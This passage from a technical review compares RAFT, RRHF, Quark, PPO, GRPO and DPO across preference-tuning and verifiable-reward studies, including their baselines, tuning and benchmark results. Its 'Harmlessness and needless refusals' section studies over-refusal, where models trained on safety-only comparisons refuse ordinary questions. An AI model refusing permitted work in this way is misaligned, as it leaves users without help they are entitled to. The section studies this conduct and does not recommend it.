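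GPT-4 judged the same comparisons and preferred RAFT to PPO by 65 to 32 when PPO's KL weight was 0.1, and by 69 to 28 when it was 0.05. Dong and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as ties. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed that RAFT was ahead, but disagreed about which PPO model came closer to it.

RAFT may have benefited from writing longer replies. They were 22% longer than PPO's with the higher KL weight and 25% longer than PPO's with the lower one. GPT-4 was instructed to consider "depth" and "level of detail", among other qualities, but not to let length influence its verdict. In one sample conversation about getting a child to do homework, the user asks whether the answer is to give the child an incentive. PPO's reply agrees in two sentences. RAFT's reply offers more advice but barely answers the question. It suggests a calm place to work,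 the right materials and some help, and warns against doing the homework for the child.

But length can't account for everything. PPO's replies were slightly shorter with the lower KL weight than with the higher one, yet they did much better with the human judges. PPO training also shortened the SFT model's replies while raising their reward by 1.3 points, so the reward did not depend on length alone.

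### How strong were the PPO baselines?

If PPO is as hard to tune as all three groups said, a lightly tuned PPO baseline may perform well below its best, and none of the papers rules this out.

For their dialogue experiment, Yuan and colleagues used PPO settings that the open-source library trlX provided for a different model, which had 6 billion parameters. They report no search for settings that suited Alpaca or LLaMA. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide to how PPO performs without much effort, but not to how well it could perform.

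Dong and colleagues did tune the KL weight and learning rate, and took most other settings from the TRL library. The more serious difference is that PPO used LoRA, while RAFT could change all the model's weights. LoRA might have limited how much PPO could learn, or it might have helped by keeping the model close to its starting point. Training RAFT with LoRA too would have helped settle this and would have fitted on the same hardware, but Dong and colleagues don't report such a run.

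RAFT also drew up to 32 responses to each prompt in a round, while PPO drew one. RAFT still finished training sooner, which makes the difference less unfair to PPO. The comparison is realistic for someone with the same eight GPUs, since they could not train all the weights with PPO. It doesn't show which algorithm learns better when more memory is available.

Lu and colleagues wrote their own PPO implementation for the toxicity and sentiment tests. For Quark, they report searching 2 to 10 reward bands, KL weights from 0 to 0.3 and 1 to 16 rounds of sampling. They give no settings for PPO, so a reader can't tell whether they tuned it as carefully as Quark.

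These weaknesses mostly favour the new methods, and the margins over PPO are often small. The results are good evidence that simple training on scored samples can perform nearly as well as an ordinary PPO run, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned one.

### Did either dialogue study test harmlessness?

RRHF's abstract reports performance comparable to PPO's on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and RAFT's main experiments also use this dataset. Neither study gives separate results for helpfulness and harmlessness. The sizes of their datasets suggest that both left out the harmlessness comparisons, although neither paper mentions this.

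Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in several batches. They called the first two batches "static", because the data came from fixed models, and the third "online", because it came from RLHF models that they kept updating. *CLHA* (2024), which presents another ranking-based training method, gives the number of comparisons in each part of the public dataset:

| Part of the HH dataset | Training | Test |
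|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first batch | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpfulness, second batch (best-of-$n$ replies) | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpfulness, online batch | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Harmlessness | 42,537 | 2,312 |

Yuan and colleagues used a version called rm-static. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rm-static"* lists 76,256 training examples and 5,103 test examples. The first two helpfulness batches together have the same number of test examples and 96,256 training examples, exactly 20,000 more than rm-static. The card describes rm-static as the portion for training reward models after SFT, so the missing 20,000 were probably set aside for SFT. These totals imply that rm-static contains no harmlessness comparisons.

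The evidence for RAFT is similar but less exact, because Dong and colleagues give rounded figures of 112,000 training and 12,500 test examples, or 124,500 in all. The complete dataset has about 169,000 examples, of which 124,503 are helpfulness comparisons. The counts for a helpful-only version in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, give the same total. Splitting the helpfulness comparisons 90/10 would give the training and test sizes that Dong and colleagues report.

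If this is right, neither reward model was trained on comparisons about harm. The evaluations didn't measure harm separately either. Yuan and colleagues asked their judges for a single verdict on each pair, and the instructions Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 mention helpfulness, relevance and accuracy but not harm.

In one of the RRHF paper's examples, the assistant has recommended vinegar for whitening clothes, and the user is thinking of also using Clorox, a brand of bleach. The RRHF model replies that Clorox is fine too and also suggests baking soda. Mixing vinegar with chlorine bleach releases poisonous chlorine gas, so a safe reply would have warned against combining them. The dataset's reply is hardly better, since it says only that Clorox is more toxic than vinegar. Yuan and colleagues present their examples as evidence that RRHF's replies have more detail, which is true of this one.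 A judge comparing the two replies for general quality could easily prefer RRHF's and miss the danger.

Some harmful requests do appear in the helpfulness data. In one of Dong and colleagues' sample prompts, a user asks how to take things from a shop without paying. PPO's reply suggests asking family for help or looking for a discount. RAFT's reply warns that stealing is illegal and suggests getting a loan or finding a way to earn money. Both replies are harmless, but a few such cases can't show which method is safer.

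Including the harmlessness data would not have been enough if the researchers still reported one average. Suppose that 70% of the test prompts are ordinary questions and 30% are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, close to the mix in the full HH test set. These scores are invented:

| Model | Ordinary questions | Harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.05 |
| Second | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.05 |

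The averages are equal, but the first model is more useful and the second handles harmful requests much better, so the ranking depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the models. The second model would win by 1.95 to 1.75 if there were equal numbers of ordinary questions and harmful requests, and the first would win on ordinary questions alone.

The training signal has the same problem. *SEAL* (2024) audited the full training set and classed 78% of the preferred replies as helpful, against 70% of the rejected ones, and 94% as harmless, against 90%. Refusals made up 4.8% of each group. Overall, then, the comparisons don't favour or discourage refusing, and a model has to learn to tell from the prompt when to refuse. The average reward doesn't show whether it has learned this, because a model that refuses too many innocent questions could get the same score as one that refuses too few dangerous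 ones.

Some newer studies treat helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses one dataset for helpfulness, with 1,878 test examples, and another for harmlessness, with 1,927, after removing long examples. It also reports experiments on the two combined.

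## What did independent comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness find?

Researchers who later compared these methods with PPO got conflicting results. In 2023, a group based mainly at Stanford found that PPO did better than a one-round version of RAFT. A year later, a group at Cohere found that RAFT did far better than PPO. None of the researchers had developed RAFT or Quark, and only one had worked on RRHF. But several were promoting another method, which usually performed best in their comparisons.

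### Imitating the best samples

For *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the Stanford group fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 instructions with answers. They then collected comparisons of the model's responses to another 10,000 instructions and used these comparisons to train it further with several methods. Some comparisons came from crowdworkers and others from a simulated crowd, made by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 13 ways.

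Their version of RAFT, which they call expert iteration, had only one round. The SFT model wrote 16 responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and they fine-tuned it on the best response to each. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003 on 805 test instructions. The simulated crowd supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments for the first column, and people supplied both for the second.

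| Method | Simulated crowd | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best-of-1024, no further training | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Quark | 35.6% | – |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so PPO's 9.4-point lead over expert iteration with human judges is too large to be due to chance, but expert iteration's lead over SFT could easily be. Showing people the best of 16 responses gave a win rate of 51%. Expert iteration, which trained on responses of that kind, achieved only about a fifth of that improvement.

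PPO also took less time and needed fewer responses. Its performance peaked after less than two hours on eight GPUs, when it had generated at most about 41,000 responses. Expert iteration needed 320,000 responses, which took about four hours to sample, followed by up to an hour of fine-tuning. By contrast, Dong and colleagues had found RAFT faster than PPO in the RAFT paper.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested RAFT itself, with fresh samples throughout training. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's own preferred replies or, for Reddit posts, with reference summaries. The table gives the win rates:

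| Method | HH, Llama-7B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $n = 4$ | 64.1% | 43.7% | 77.9% |
| RAFT, $n = 4$ | 63.3% | 42.1% | 73.2% |
| RLOO, $n = 2$ | 62.2% | 47.6% | 74.2% |
| RAFT, $n = 2$ | 58.4% | 37.7% | 72.1% |
| DPO | 61.9% | 39.0% | 66.6% |
| REINFORCE | 55.3% | 37.9% | 70.7% |
| Plain policy gradient with a value model | 52.3% | 36.4% | 70.4% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 29.2% | 67.6% |

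With four samples per prompt, RAFT beat PPO by 31 points on HH with Llama, 13 with Pythia and 6 on summaries. RLOO beat RAFT in every comparison, but with four samples its lead on HH was only 0.8 points with Llama and 1.6 with Pythia, which could be due to chance. Its lead was larger with two samples, especially with Pythia. On HH, RLOO with Pythia did better with two samples than with four. There is no obvious reason why extra samples would hurt performance, so results may vary by several points between training runs.

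### Why did PPO do so well in one study and so badly in the other?

Ahmadian and colleagues found a 20-point gap between PPO and the plain policy gradient with Llama. Their plain policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio. Only $\lambda$ had mattered much when they tested PPO's parts, so most of the gap probably comes from a lower $\lambda$ in the PPO run.

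Dubois and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. In this respect, their PPO was closer to what Ahmadian and colleagues call a plain policy gradient than to what they call PPO.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also set $\lambda$ to 1, and their PPO did well on HH. They started from Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's replies to the SFT model's by 58 to 13, with 29 ties. They recommend running PPO with larger batches, normalised advantages, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy, but on HH these three changes together raised PPO's score on a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. The SFT model scored 0.532. Doubling the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.2 had a larger effect, lowering PPO's score to 0.629.

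This doesn't prove that $\lambda$ was responsible, because Xu and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times the one Ahmadian and colleagues settled on, although they had tried the higher rate too.

Reply length also suggests that the Cohere group's PPO run on Llama was weak. Its 16.5-token replies were too short for most useful advice, whereas Dong and colleagues' PPO runs on the same base model produced replies of more than 120 tokens.

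The amount of tuning differed too. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RAFT and RLOO. Dubois and colleagues put more work into PPO because they wanted to publish an implementation that others could rely on. They chose the KL weight separately for human and simulated feedback, and found that PPO reached much higher rewards when they initialized the value model from the reward model instead of the SFT model.

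Expert iteration was a weaker baseline than RAFT. It sampled only once, from the SFT model, whereas RAFT sampled from the current policy roughly a hundred times in the Llama experiment. Most of RAFT's gains in the original experiments came from repeated rounds, so expert iteration's poor result is weak evidence of what a full RAFT run would have achieved.

The judges' preference for longer answers may have widened the gap in both studies. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and the simulated crowd 64%. With human feedback, responses averaged 278 characters after SFT, 458 after expert iteration and 683 after PPO, and win rates rose in the same order. In the Cohere group's Llama experiment, PPO had the shortest replies and the lowest win rate.

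Length doesn't fully explain the win rates, because DPO's replies in that experiment were far longer than RAFT's but won slightly less often. Longer answers are also not necessarily more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the PPO model that Dubois and colleagues trained on human feedback gave a long history that included "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", though Bismarck was chancellor of Germany and never mayor of Berlin.

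### A comparison with equal tuning

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared 17 algorithms and gave each the same amount of tuning, which reduces tuning's influence on the results. For each algorithm, they picked three settings and tried every combination of three values per setting, starting from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

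They didn't include RRHF or Quark. RAFT's closest relative in the benchmark is "Best of N Cloning", which trains the model to imitate the best of two, four or eight samples. The table gives win rates over the SFT model for this method and four others, according to reward models of two sizes:

| Method | HH, 2B judge | HH, 7B judge | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
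| DPO | 67% | 69% | 62% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 64% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| GRPO | 63% | 68% | 65% | 75% |
| PPO | 57% | 59% | 54% | 58% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 52% | 58% | 64% | 68% |

The 7B figures are probably more reliable, because the reward during training also came from a 2B model. By those figures, PPO and best-of-n cloning tied on HH, and cloning scored ten points higher on summaries. PPO did not do as badly as it had for Ahmadian and colleagues, but it trailed simpler reinforcement-learning methods on both tasks.

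The abstract lists best-of-n among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms. This matches the results on summarization but not on HH, where GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline all did clearly better. DPO had an advantage over its usual form because Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training instead of using a fixed dataset.

These percentages are rough because each comes from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. Its mistakes pull win rates towards 50% and make good methods look more alike than they are. An equal tuning budget also doesn't guarantee equally good tuning, because three values might include a good setting for one algorithm and miss it for another.

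### Was Quark given a fair test?

Quark did no better than SFT in *AlpacaFarm*, even though the reward of its samples rose during training. But Dubois and colleagues used only the version that trains on the top reward band. Lu and colleagues had found that this version made GPT-2's writing much less fluent and varied.

Dubois and colleagues trained only on the top band because this worked better in their early tests than training on all bands. On a simple sentiment task, a stronger KL penalty made up for any loss of fluency. To save computation, they also discarded old samples after each round, whereas the original method keeps them.

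The experiment used only the top band, so the reward token carried no information and the experiment tested a kind of filtering rather than learning from labels. The filter may also have been poor, because each batch had one response to each of 512 instructions, and selecting the top band from such a batch favours easy instructions. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used separate bands for each prompt to avoid this problem.

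*AlpacaFarm* also includes a method with just two labels, which did worse still, at 32.4%. This method trains on preferred responses with a "positive" token and on rejected ones with a "negative" token. Unlike Quark, it never samples from the improved policy, and much of Quark's benefit depends on that step. Neither result rules out that full Quark, with bands for each prompt, would do well on instructions.

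### RRHF's mixed results

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared RRHF with their own ranking method, PRO. RRHF compares candidates two at a time, while PRO trains the policy to prefer the best candidate to all the others together, then the second best to all those below it, and so on. PRO keeps RRHF's length-averaged score and likelihood loss.

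They trained LLaMA-7B on HH and scored the results with a reward model they hadn't used in training. They reported results on harmlessness prompts separately, which makes this the most direct evidence on RRHF's harmlessness in these comparisons. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two columns are for training on the dataset's two replies to each prompt, and the last two add a ChatGPT reply as a third candidate. The helpfulness scores are for the first batch of HH's helpfulness data.

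| Method | Harmless, two replies | Helpful, two replies | Harmless, with ChatGPT | Helpful, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best reply | 56.0 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| RLHF | 55.1 | 42.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 50.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| RRHF | 54.0 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| PRO | 63.0 | 48.5 | 73.1 | 64.8 |

When trained only on the dataset's replies, RRHF scored seven points higher than SFT on helpfulness but two points lower on harmlessness. RRHF averaged 52.3 over all the test prompts and SFT averaged 48.8, so the loss on harmlessness isn't visible in the averages.

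Adding ChatGPT's reply helped every method, and RRHF then beat RLHF on both measures. But SFT on the highest-scoring reply did better than RRHF on harmlessness and almost as well on helpfulness, and its overall average was slightly higher, at 63.8 against 63.1. When the third reply came from Alpaca instead, SFT on the best reply scored 57.7 and RRHF scored 55.4.

This conflicts with the RRHF paper, where Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking loss helped more than imitating the best candidate did. The starting model may explain the difference. Their test used Alpaca, which already scored about as well as its best candidates and so had little to gain from copying them, whereas LLaMA had much more to learn from a good reply.

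The RLHF baseline may have been weak. With only the dataset's replies, it scored 48.9 overall, about the same as SFT. So RRHF's lead over it is no better evidence that RRHF beats a well-tuned PPO than the original comparisons were.

Xu and colleagues had a much stronger PPO baseline, and RRHF did badly against it. They had GPT-4 compare each model's replies to 100 HH prompts with those of the SFT model:

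| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| DPO | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| PRO | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| RRHF | 29 | 37 | 34 |

RRHF was no better than SFT. A separate reward model also scored the two almost equally, at 0.523 for RRHF and 0.532 for SFT, compared with 0.718 for PPO.

The comparison probably left out the model's own samples, the most useful part of RRHF's training data. Xu and colleagues describe RRHF as a method that learns directly from preference data without a reward function, which suggests that they trained it only on the dataset's two replies to each prompt. In the original RRHF experiments, training on those replies alone made Alpaca slightly worse, while adding Alpaca's own samples brought it level with PPO. The comparison is therefore good evidence that RRHF on fixed preference pairs can't match a good PPO run, but weaker evidence about RRHF with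 well-chosen candidates.

### Harmlessness and needless refusals

Most of these comparisons measured only helpfulness. Ahmadian and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues both report HH training sets of 112,000 pairs, the same size as in the RAFT paper, which suggests that they too left out the harmlessness pairs. Xu and colleagues used the full dataset, but both they and Ahmadian and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which reply was "more helpful". GPT-4 could therefore mark down a model for correctly refusing a dangerous request.

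The harmlessness scores from Song and colleagues also have problems. They come from a reward model's overall rating of each reply, not from a check for dangerous content. When the researchers removed PRO's likelihood loss, the score on harmlessness prompts rose from 63.0 to 67.2, but the replies shared far less wording with those in the dataset. The researchers suggest that harmlessness was easier to improve than helpfulness because it depends largely on style and politeness. If so, a polite reply containing dangerous advice could still score well.

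Human and automated judges disagreed on these prompts too. GPT-4 rated PRO's replies better than the dataset's preferred replies in 60% of comparisons and worse in 35%, leaving at most 5% as ties. Human annotators called 55% of the same comparisons ties and slightly favoured the dataset's replies, by 25% to 20%. The samples seem to have been very small, perhaps 20 prompts, so the annotators' slight preference is weak evidence, but the difference in ties is large.

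A better test measures at least how often a model gives harmful answers and how useful it is otherwise. Xu and colleagues did this for PPO and DPO with SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. Llama-2-7B gave safe responses 99.9% of the time after several rounds of DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Despite these similar safety rates, PPO scored 1.69 on helpfulness and DPO scored −2.96, relative to a published model called Beaver.

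Another of their experiments shows how a reward model can teach needless refusal. The next table gives the results for PPO with different training comparisons:

| Comparisons used | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs where both replies are unsafe | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply | −8.04 | 94.9% |

In the last case, the model often refused to answer questions. Every remaining comparison was between a safe reply and an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only about safety, and a refusal is always safe. Switching from PPO to RAFT, RRHF or Quark wouldn't solve this. If the reward model scores refusals highest, RAFT will select them, RRHF will rank them first and Quark will put them in the top band.

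*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) counts needless refusals directly. It compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. After DPO, the models refused every harmful prompt and only 11% of harmless ones, close to the rate of needless refusals before any safety training. SFT alone led to more needless refusals. But DPO badly damaged the models' writing, and 94–95% of their refusals were low quality, while refusals after SFT alone were more fluent.

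The models learned how to phrase a refusal in Hausa from SFT, and learned when to refuse from comparisons of good and bad replies. RAFT trains only on good replies, while RRHF combines imitation with comparison, so RRHF might refuse more selectively than RAFT. This is a guess based on results for a different method and language. It may also be wrong because RAFT imitates the policy's own replies, and a good reward model would filter out needless refusals among them.

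*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) measures refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that a model rarely has reason to refuse. Models trained with standard RLHF methods refused more of these questions than models trained with the paper's method, which combines separately trained preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper suggests that RLHF training over-optimised the reward, pushing harmlessness so far that the models became overcautious.

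*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) reports a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, measured after training Alpaca-7B on HH several times with different weights on the two goals. Its training method prepares a model for best-of-n sampling. The method gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than ordinary training when the model was sampled that way, but ordinary training was at least as good otherwise. How a method compares can therefore depend on whether the test allows one response or several, which matters for RAFT because its training already uses best-of-n.

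Refusal also varies with the type of harmful request. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports refusal rates for seven types, as well as results on four harmlessness and four helpfulness benchmarks. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, DPO scored 0.51 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 with Qwen-2-7B. The paper's new method, which adjusts the reward for each task's difficulty, scored 0.94 and 0.88. It also matched or outperformed GRPO on helpfulness, so its safety gains didn't come from refusing everything.

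### The rankings side by side

The last table lists the main methods from best to worst in each comparison. The order for Ahmadian and colleagues is based on their results with four samples per prompt. Many neighbouring methods have scores so close that their order could be due to chance.

| Study and task | Starting model | Judge | Order of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, instructions | LLaMA-7B | Crowdworkers | PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration, SFT |
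| Dubois and colleagues, instructions | LLaMA-7B | Simulated crowd | PPO and DPO tied, best-of-1024, expert iteration, SFT, Quark |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, HH | Llama-7B and Pythia-6.9B | GPT-4 | RLOO, RAFT, DPO, PPO |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, summaries | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-4 | RLOO, RAFT, PPO, DPO |
| Song and colleagues, HH with the dataset's replies | LLaMA-7B | Separate reward model | PRO, DPO, RRHF, RLHF, SFT |
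| Song and colleagues, HH with ChatGPT's replies added | LLaMA-7B | Separate reward model | PRO, DPO, SFT on the best reply, RRHF, RLHF |
| Xu and colleagues, HH | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | PPO, DPO, PRO, SFT, RRHF |
| Spangher and colleagues, HH | Gemma 2B | 7B reward model | DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline tied, GRPO, PPO, best-of-n cloning |
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries | Gemma 2B | 7B reward model | GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline tied, best-of-n cloning, PPO |

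## Does RAFT keep up with newer reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers?

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right. The reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 (or −1) for a wrong one, so there is no need to train a reward model on human comparisons. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, spread quickly after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

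Right-or-wrong rewards suit RAFT. Ignoring the size of reward differences costs nothing when only two rewards are possible, and a RAFT-trained policy can't learn to exploit a reward model that doesn't exist. RAFT also became a useful baseline for GRPO, which gives each of $n$ responses to a prompt the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $n$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. RAFT trains on the right answer and ignores the other three. Comparing the two methods therefore shows how much a policy gains from its wrong answers.

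### The objective with right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose RAFT samples $n$ responses to a prompt, keeps one right response at random, and skips the prompt if there is none. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of answering correctly and $C$ the set of right responses. The kept response is a random draw from the policy's right responses, so its average gradient is

$$\sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}$$

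RAFT finds at least one right response with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The expected update is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\; \nabla_\theta\, p$$

A plain policy gradient follows $\nabla_\theta\, p$ alone, so the fraction is the extra weight that RAFT gives the prompt. With $n = 4$, this weight is 3.44 for a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time and 1.11 for one it solves 90% of the time.

Integrating the fraction gives the objective itself:

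$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The numerator is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. RAFT therefore maximises pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on up to $n$. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\log p$ plus a constant.

Davis and Recht (2025) derive the same objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* for a version that averages over all the right responses to a prompt. They show that GRPO also maximises an increasing function of $p$, which approaches $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for large groups of responses. Their general formula gives GRPO's weights for small groups too:

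| Method | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAFT, $n = 4$ | 3.44 | 1.88 | 1.11 |
| RAFT, very large $n$ | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, $n = 4$ | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.69 |
| GRPO, very large $n$ | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

RAFT favours hard prompts. GRPO with large groups favours both hard and easy ones, but with four responses it treats prompts almost equally.

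Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain $p$. A policy that could represent any distribution would maximize all of them by always answering correctly. The weights matter only when the model has too little capacity or training time to do well on every prompt. None of the methods can make progress on a prompt that the policy never solves.

RAFT's extra weight on hard prompts also depends on keeping a fixed number of responses per prompt or averaging within each prompt. If RAFT instead keeps every correct response and counts each one equally, it keeps $np$ of them on average, and the expected update is $n\nabla_\theta\, p$, which gives hard prompts no extra weight. Several of the recent experiments use this version.

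### RAFT++ and GRPO on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 problems. Each round used 1,024 problems with four responses to each. They tuned every algorithm and tested the models on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, averaging accuracy over 16 answers per problem.

They also introduced two variants. *RAFT++* trains only on right answers, like RAFT, but adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. *Reinforce-Rej* is a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and −1 that skips any prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong. The table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks:

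| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT came close to PPO with both models, but trailed GRPO by 4.0 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. RAFT++ cut those gaps to 0.2 and 0.8. The paper's claim that RAFT is competitive with GRPO therefore holds much better for RAFT++, which restores two of the PPO components that RAFT left out.

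RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds. Its progress then slowed as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

To find out why GRPO beat plain Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one step at a time on Llama. Skipping prompts with only wrong answers gave the largest improvement. When all four answers are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of each but has no correct answer to reinforce. GRPO learns nothing from such a prompt, because the four advantages are zero. Skipping prompts with only right answers helped little. Dividing by the standard deviation also helped little, which is consistent with the table of weights, where GRPO's weights are nearly flat with four responses.

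One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also makes the advantages zero when every answer is wrong, so it should have helped as much as skipping those prompts. But it didn't improve the reward, and it made the policy drift further from its starting point.

### Where RAFT falls behind

Three studies from 2026 found larger gaps. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. They compared GRPO with RAFT and with RGRA, their own simplification of GRPO, which has no probability ratio or clipping. The table gives average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks:

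| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 17.2% | 32.8% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 19.0% | 36.0% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 20.1% | 37.3% |
| RGRA | 26.5% | 20.2% | 38.3% |

(The paper prints 13.4% for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2%.)

Under RAFT, the smallest model's reward collapsed within 20 training steps, and its answers shrank to almost nothing. A version of GRPO that ignored negative advantages also collapsed, and Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential.

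That claim is too strong for the two larger models, which RAFT improved. The reward may also have contributed to the collapse. Responses earned 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for the requested format, and RAFT trained on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Unless RAFT skipped prompts without a right answer, it would have trained the model to imitate well-formatted wrong answers, and a weak model produces many of those. RAFT also had no KL penalty, while GRPO had a small one.

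However, the averages may overstate RAFT's performance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. RAFT beat GRPO by 25% to 20% on one benchmark, a gap that could be two problems out of 40. Without that benchmark, GRPO's average lead would be 2.9 points instead of 1.3. The scores have no error bars.

Chaudhry's comparison is more tightly controlled. He registered his hypotheses before training and ran each main condition with three random seeds. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and report a single number. He trained Qwen3-4B with each method on at most 100 problems.

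For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses to each problem from the untrained model and fine-tuned on all the right ones. He tried 27 combinations of settings for this method across the three sets of problems, and used a single published recipe for GRPO. The untrained model scored 67.3%. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, with standard deviations across seeds:

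| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% ± 1.1 | 74.3% ± 3.9 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% ± 1.0 | 78.8% ± 0.5 |
| Mixed, without those always or never solved | 66.9% ± 1.1 | 77.8% ± 1.7 |

GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than rejection sampling, although both methods had 19,200 responses in the first two rows. Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of these, GRPO models solved 41–58%, and models trained by rejection sampling did no better than the untrained one.

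The last row shows a test of whether GRPO does better because uninformative problems don't affect its training. Chaudhry predicted that removing those problems in advance would close most of the gap between rejection sampling and GRPO, but it closed none of it. GRPO's lead must come from something else, such as its use of wrong answers or its fresh samples. Resampling three times closed about 30% of the gap on the last set of problems.

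This doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT drew new samples in every round from a much larger set of problems. Chaudhry also kept every correct response, so most training examples came from easy problems. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. Keeping one response per problem, as the original RAFT does, might have narrowed the gap.

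In *Aletheia*, RAFT sampled from the current policy throughout training, so comparing it with GRPO is a cleaner test of the effect of training on wrong answers. The models had to pick the correct program from a list of two to five. GRPO beat RAFT by about 12.6 points at each of three sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from guessing. With larger models, RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell.

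RAFT did much better when the wrong programs were nearly right. On that test, the 14-billion-parameter models scored 65.2% with RAFT and 66.8% with GRPO. RAFT also used about a third as much computing power per training step at that size, so it can be a sensible choice when computing power is limited.

### Giving hard prompts more samples

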